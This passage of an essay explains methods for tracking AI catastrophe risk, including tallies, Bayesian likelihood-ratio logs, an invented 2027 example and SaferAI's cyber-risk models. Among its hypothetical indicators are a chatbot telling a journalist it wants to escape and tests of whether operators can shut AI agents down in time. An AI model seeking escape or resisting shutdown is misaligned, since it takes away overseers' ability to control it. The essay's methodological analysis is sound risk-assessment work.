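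David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested ACH on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Some had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the others used whatever method they liked. All the analysts judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from evidence whose statistics they were given, so there was a correct answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and coherent. Both groups' probabilities changed when the researchers split a hypothesis into parts.

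A mechanical correction helped much more than the training. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The study was small, the task was artificial, and analysts may not use a method well when they have just learned it. The result still suggests that marking evidence in a table isn't enough if analysts then have to turn the marks into probabilities in their heads.

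### Which conditions hold for an AI catastrophe?

Every success described here depended on many similar cases with known outcomes, at least for checking the method. No such cases exist for an AI catastrophe. Training a model on small AI incidents might help to forecast small incidents, but it would not show how those relate to a catastrophe.

Dawes thought that being unable to measure an outcome was a reason to use simple sums. For example, admissions committees would like to predict who will have a fulfilling career, which nobody can measure for at least 20 years. They know that ability and past work make one more likely, so Dawes suggested adding these up instead of relying on unaided intuition. Equal weights can also help settle an argument. When Denver's police and their critics disagreed about a new bullet, two researchers gave equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury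 and the risk to bystanders. They found a bullet that was better than the old one on all three, and the city adopted it.

This is probably the best argument for an AI index. But it requires people to agree on the direction of each indicator, and with AI they sometimes don't. For example, a lack of safe, very capable AI by 2070 worried the experts in the Conditional Trees study but reassured the superforecasters. One group must have the sign wrong, which is the most damaging error for a simple sum.

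The indicators also shouldn't be strongly negatively correlated. Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most capable models and have the best scores on FLI's safety index, so capability and poor safety practice are negatively correlated across companies. If an index added the two, the weights could determine which company looks most dangerous.

Ranking companies resembles the tasks that Dawes studied, and asking whether this year looks worse than last year resembles them less closely. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires an absolute level rather than a comparison, and the evidence for simple sums doesn't cover that. Neither method has past catastrophes to learn from. But Dawes's evidence that formulas combine information better than people do doesn't favor flat points in particular, because adding weights of evidence in log-odds is also a formula. Both methods leave people to choose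 and code the evidence, which they are good at.

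## How would one build an AI tracker that updates by Bayes' theorem?

The arithmetic for a Bayesian tracker is only slightly harder than for a running tally, and most of the work is writing things down before the news arrives.

### Setting up the log

The keeper first chooses an event and a deadline that outsiders could check, such as the earlier example of an accident with an AI system that kills more than a thousand people before 1 January 2036. The keeper then publishes a prior, say 5%, with the reasons for it. A panel could supply the prior by the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymous feedback in between. Because the deadline is fixed, the probability falls as time passes without the event. If the 5% is spread evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, a first year without the accident lowers it to about 4.5%.

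Then the keeper lists the indicators for the coming year and writes down two likelihoods for each, one in case the accident is coming and one in case it isn't. Here is an invented log for 2027:

| Indicator | If coming | If not | Ratio if it appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power regulator reports a near miss caused by AI agents | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| A second agency reports the same near miss | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
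| Tests find that grid operators can shut the agents down in time | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 2 |
| A chatbot tells a journalist that it wants to escape | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The last column is needed because the absence of a sign is usually evidence too. The second row assumes that the first report is already out. Without that assumption, the second agency's report would have chances of 30% and 15%, a ratio of 2.

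It's important to do this before the news arrives, because a vivid event can distort the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give a recent, high-profile failure too much weight compared with duller, more common risks. Someone who has just watched the chatbot interview may find it hard to believe that it was equally likely either way.

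People who dislike stating percentages can use words, as Shiller and colleagues do to rate the *support* and *demandingness* of evidence in their model of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines support as how much more likely an indicator is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one, and demandingness as how rarely unconscious systems have it. Shiller and colleagues rate both on a nine-point scale, on which "moderate" support means a ratio of 3, "strong" 8 and "overwhelming" 50.

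The two ratings limit each other. If half of all unconscious systems have a feature, even "overwhelming" support gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2, because the chance that a conscious system has it can't exceed 100%. Likewise, in the AI tracker, a warning sign that would appear in half of all years even if the outcome weren't coming can at most double the odds of that outcome, however frightening the sign is.

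The keeper also groups overlapping indicators. In an example from Shiller and colleagues, this stops 20 tests of a model's grammar from outweighing two tests of whether it understands meaning.

Finally, the keeper publishes the whole log, with each ratio, the reason for it and the date. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommended a similar record of assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that a modeller can see which assumptions new information has undermined. The participants generally agreed that substantive new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates in addition to scheduled ones.

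### Four news items under three rules

Suppose all four events in the log happen in 2027, in the order listed. The tally adds 5 points for each alarming event and subtracts 5 for the reassuring one. Naive multiplication uses the ratio each event would have alone, while the conditional update uses the ratios in the log.

| After | Tally | Naive multiplication | Conditional update |
|---|---|---|---|
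| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Regulator's report | 10% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Second agency's report | 15% | 29.6% | 20.2% |
| Shutdown tests | 10% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Chatbot story | 15% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Same news from a 50% start | 60% | 72.7% | 61.5% |

Conditional updating multiplies the odds by 4 × 1.2 × 1/3 × 1 = 1.6, which raises them from 1:19 to 1.6:19, a probability of 7.8%. The tally ends at about twice that, and a third of its final value comes from the chatbot story.

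The tally and the conditional update both started at 50% and ended almost in agreement, but only by luck. After the second report, the tally stood at 60% and the conditional update at 83%. The shutdown tests then lowered the conditional update by 21 points and the tally by only 5, to 55%, where it would have ended if the chatbot story hadn't raised it back to 60%. Near 50%, adding or subtracting fixed points does little harm only if the points match the strength of the evidence, and here every item got the same number.

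### What if the ratios are guesses?

A sceptic could reasonably object that the 4 and the 1.2 are as arbitrary as the +5, and that using Bayes' theorem only hides this. The consciousness model shows how much can depend on a choice that few readers will notice. "Weak" support stands for a ratio of 1.5, but the model multiplies support by 8 for features that are extremely rare in unconscious systems, so a weak but very rare feature gets a ratio of 9.8. Shiller and colleagues justify the multiplier by the intuition that rare features deserve more weight, but a likelihood ratio already accounts for rarity. When they tried a scale with fewer categories, the results pointed the same way but were much more moderate for the systems that had moved a lot.

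The keeper of a tally is also guessing, though. Moving from 5% to 10% implies a ratio of 2.1, and moving from 10% to 15% implies one of 1.6. The keeper therefore gave the chatbot story a ratio of 1.6, which they might not have agreed to if asked. In a published log, a reader can find the guess and change it. A reader who thinks the regulator's report deserves a 2 instead of a 4 gets a total ratio of 0.8 and a final probability of 4.0%, so for that reader the year was slightly good news.

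Ranges show the uncertainty in these guesses better than single ratios do. If the first report's ratio is between 2 and 6, the second's between 1 and 1.5, and the shutdown tests' between 1/4 and 1/2, the combined ratio is between 0.5 and 4.5, and the probability ends between 2.6% and 19%. All three guesses would have to be off in the same direction to reach either extreme. Even so, the tally's 15% is inside the range, and with guesses this loose we couldn't say it was wrong.

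If the keeper had started at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average for extinction in the Conditional Trees study, the tally would end at 10.25%. Bayes' theorem would give 1.1%, even with the most alarming likelihood ratios in the range. So when the prior is low, the choice between the tally and Bayes' theorem can matter more than the guessed ratios.

In principle, the likelihoods can also be tested, because together with the prior they imply a forecast. The regulator's report should appear with probability 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%. If a keeper logged a hundred indicators with that probability, about 11 or 12 should appear.

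This mostly tests the "if not" column. Suppose the true chance of the report is 80% if the accident is coming, not 40%. The ratio should then be 8, but the forecast for the report only rises to 13.5%, and it would take a very long record to notice the difference. The "if coming" column gets a proper test only if the accident happens. Studies that ask for conditional forecasts, as Conditional Trees did, give another estimate of the ratios, but those forecasts are judgements too.

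### Does the prior decide everything?

The four news items have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raises a prior of 0.25% to 0.4%, one of 5% to 7.8%, one of 17% to 25%, and one of 50% to 62%. Anyone who knows the prior could have guessed the updated probability fairly well without reading the news.

Shiller and colleagues also had to choose a prior. They gave every system 1/6, partly because this makes the differences between systems easy to see. Their evidence about the language models of 2024 had a combined ratio of 0.43, which lowers 1/6 to about 8%. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that those models had an 8% chance of being conscious. With a prior of 50%, the same evidence gives 30%. A reader of the launch post, *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways*, worried that choices of prior are often very arbitrary and might have very different implications.

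They showed several priors side by side and put more trust in the results that didn't depend on the choice of prior. With every prior they tried, the evidence almost always pointed in the same direction for a given system, and the systems stayed in the same order. An AI tracker can likewise publish the combined ratio of 1.6 as its main result, next to a table of priors, and let readers multiply their own prior odds by that ratio.

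Conditional Trees reports starting probabilities of 17% for the experts and 0.25% for the superforecasters, so their odds differ by a factor of 82. If both groups accept the same likelihood ratios, that factor stays at 82 however much news arrives. Four independent audits with a ratio of 3 each would raise the superforecasters only to about 17%, where the experts started. Evidence for the outcome brings the two probabilities close together only when its combined ratio is much larger than 82. With a ratio of 10,000, the superforecasters would reach 96% and the experts 99.95%.

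People can't use the tracker to decide what to believe about AI catastrophe, but they can use it to work out how far the year's news should change their beliefs. They can't use a tally for this, because its points are tied to its starting number.

### The hypothesis nobody listed

"The accident happens" and "it doesn't" cover every possible outcome, but the likelihoods are less reliable. To say that a near miss has a 10% chance if the accident isn't coming, the keeper has to average over all the ways things could go well, including ones nobody has thought of.

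This is a bigger problem for trackers that compare scenarios. Suppose two scenarios have 45% each, and the keeper reserves 10% for "something else". Then something happens that had a 2% chance under each of the two scenarios. If it also had a 2% chance under "something else", the probabilities stay the same. If it had a 20% chance, the probability of "something else" rises from 10% to 53%. The result depends almost entirely on how likely the event was under "something else", a scenario with no content.

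Shiller and colleagues considered adding an unknown theory to their 13 perspectives on consciousness but decided against it, because they knew neither what prior to give it nor what it would predict. They accept that their results therefore reflect the current theories and not every possibility. An item that had a 2% chance under every listed hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probabilities, but a tracker's keeper who sees a few such items in one year has reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

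### Ranges and false precision

A figure of 7.8% looks like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than a score that is obviously somebody's opinion. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly worried that, when the data are poor, extra detail in a model can create a false sense of accuracy and make the results very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

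One remedy is to publish the range of 2.6% to 19% instead of the single figure of 7.8%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues for something similar in Bayesian networks, where a spread of plausible values can replace a single score for each variable. *Imprecise probability* goes further and represents a belief as a set of probabilities. The tracker's keeper updates every probability in the set and reports the lowest and the highest. If the priors run from 0.25% to 17%, updating on the year's news gives a range of 0.4% to 25%.

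The drawback is that evidence does little to narrow a very wide range of starting probabilities. Someone who starts with everything from 0% to 100% will still have that full range after any amount of ordinary evidence. A range also leaves open which end to act on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that this depends on the purpose, since enforcing a safety threshold may call for a cautious upper estimate, while a rough or low estimate may be enough for deciding which safeguards to fund first.

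An open score would be safer if people read it only as a score, but the headlines about the clocks suggest that many don't. A range of 2.6% to 19% looks unimpressive, which is probably an advantage here.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed recent attempt to put numbers on AI risk with Bayesian networks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, the expected yearly damage is

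number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI splits it into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. Every step has to work, and experts judge each one on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, raising each step's chance of success from 80% to 85% raises the overall chance from 11% to 20%.

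SaferAI first estimated all these numbers for a world without useful AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. This method differs from the 2027 log because the experts stated the risk given the test result, so nobody had to estimate how likely the result would be in a world heading for disaster.

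SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each was asked to estimate ten quantities for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons, and to do it again after a discussion led by superforecasters. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

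In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell. SaferAI traces this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The shape of the ranges also contributed. The estimates for the world without AI had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges for the world with AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

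SaferAI compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the small-firm scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its factors, so if two are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

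SaferAI says it hasn't checked the models against real incidents and assumes that defenders don't react, and it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It also treats the factors as independent. Suppose the number of attacks is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and the damage per attack is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million. If the two are independent, the expected total is $400 million. If the higher number of attacks always occurs with the higher damage per attack, it is $500 million.

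Other groups have begun making similar estimates. In July 2026, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated that median expected yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI helps attackers write worms that destroy data. It rates every estimate as highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence patchy.

### Would it be better just to ask?

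A critic who commented on SaferAI's account of its method doubted that the multiplication helps, and suggested describing the AI model to the experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as attacks multiplying once they become very profitable, or defenders spending more once they are losing money. The critic also thought that getting experts to agree on narrow facts hides their disagreement inside the organiser's own model, which most of them might reject.

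SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about, and that each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which is what defenders need to know. But SaferAI conceded that it didn't know whether the gain from narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied together, and said it would like to try both methods and use one to calibrate the other.

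The same question arises for the 2027 log, and trying both seems right there too. At the end of the year, the keeper can ask a few people who followed the news but haven't seen the log for their probability before and after the year's events. If they went from 5% to 15% and the log went from 5% to 7.8%, either they overreacted or the log left something out. The comparison won't settle which, but it shows the keeper what to check.

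*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends keeping several models with different assumptions, since no past catastrophe can show which one is right. Their estimates of the damage may differ even when the same safeguard helps most in all of them, and that may be enough to make a decision.

### Four quick tests

Readers can run the following tests on any tracker that publishes its rule, without data about catastrophes. The tests detect faults in the rule but not bad judgement, so a tracker that gave every item a likelihood ratio of 1, and therefore never updated, would pass them all.

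To check whether the order of the news affects the result, the keeper can shuffle the year's items and recalculate. A tally with a cap or decay can fail this test. The conditional update passes if the keeper adjusts the ratios to the new order. For example, if the second agency's report comes first, it gets the full 2, and the regulator's report then gets 2.4 instead of 4, so the product is still 4.8. With a panel, the keeper could give two groups the same clippings in opposite orders.

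One test is to rescale an indicator, for example by replacing the amount of compute with its logarithm or the number of incidents with incidents per month, and check whether the ranking changes, as it did for companies X and Y. The conditional update passes this test if the person keeping the tracker also converts the expectations to the new scale.

Entering the regulator's report twice raises the tally from 15% to 20% and the result of naive multiplication from 12.3% to 36%. The conditional update stays at 7.8%, because an exact copy of a report already counted has a likelihood ratio of 1. In an index of six equally weighted tests, entering one test twice raises its share of the total weight from 17% to 29%.

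A tracker's probabilities for an outcome and its complement should add up to 100%. Suppose the chance that the accident doesn't happen starts at 95%. The conditional update divides the odds by 1.6 and ends at 92.2%, which matches the 7.8% chance that the accident does happen. The tally also passes, with 85%, if its keeper reverses the sign of every point. An index that uses a geometric mean fails.

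A harder version of this last test is to have a second person keep the safety tally without seeing the first one. The keeper of the risk tally added 5 points for the chatbot story, but someone tracking safety might well not think to subtract any. The further the sum of the two totals is from 100, the more the number depends on who is keeping it and what they were asked to look for.
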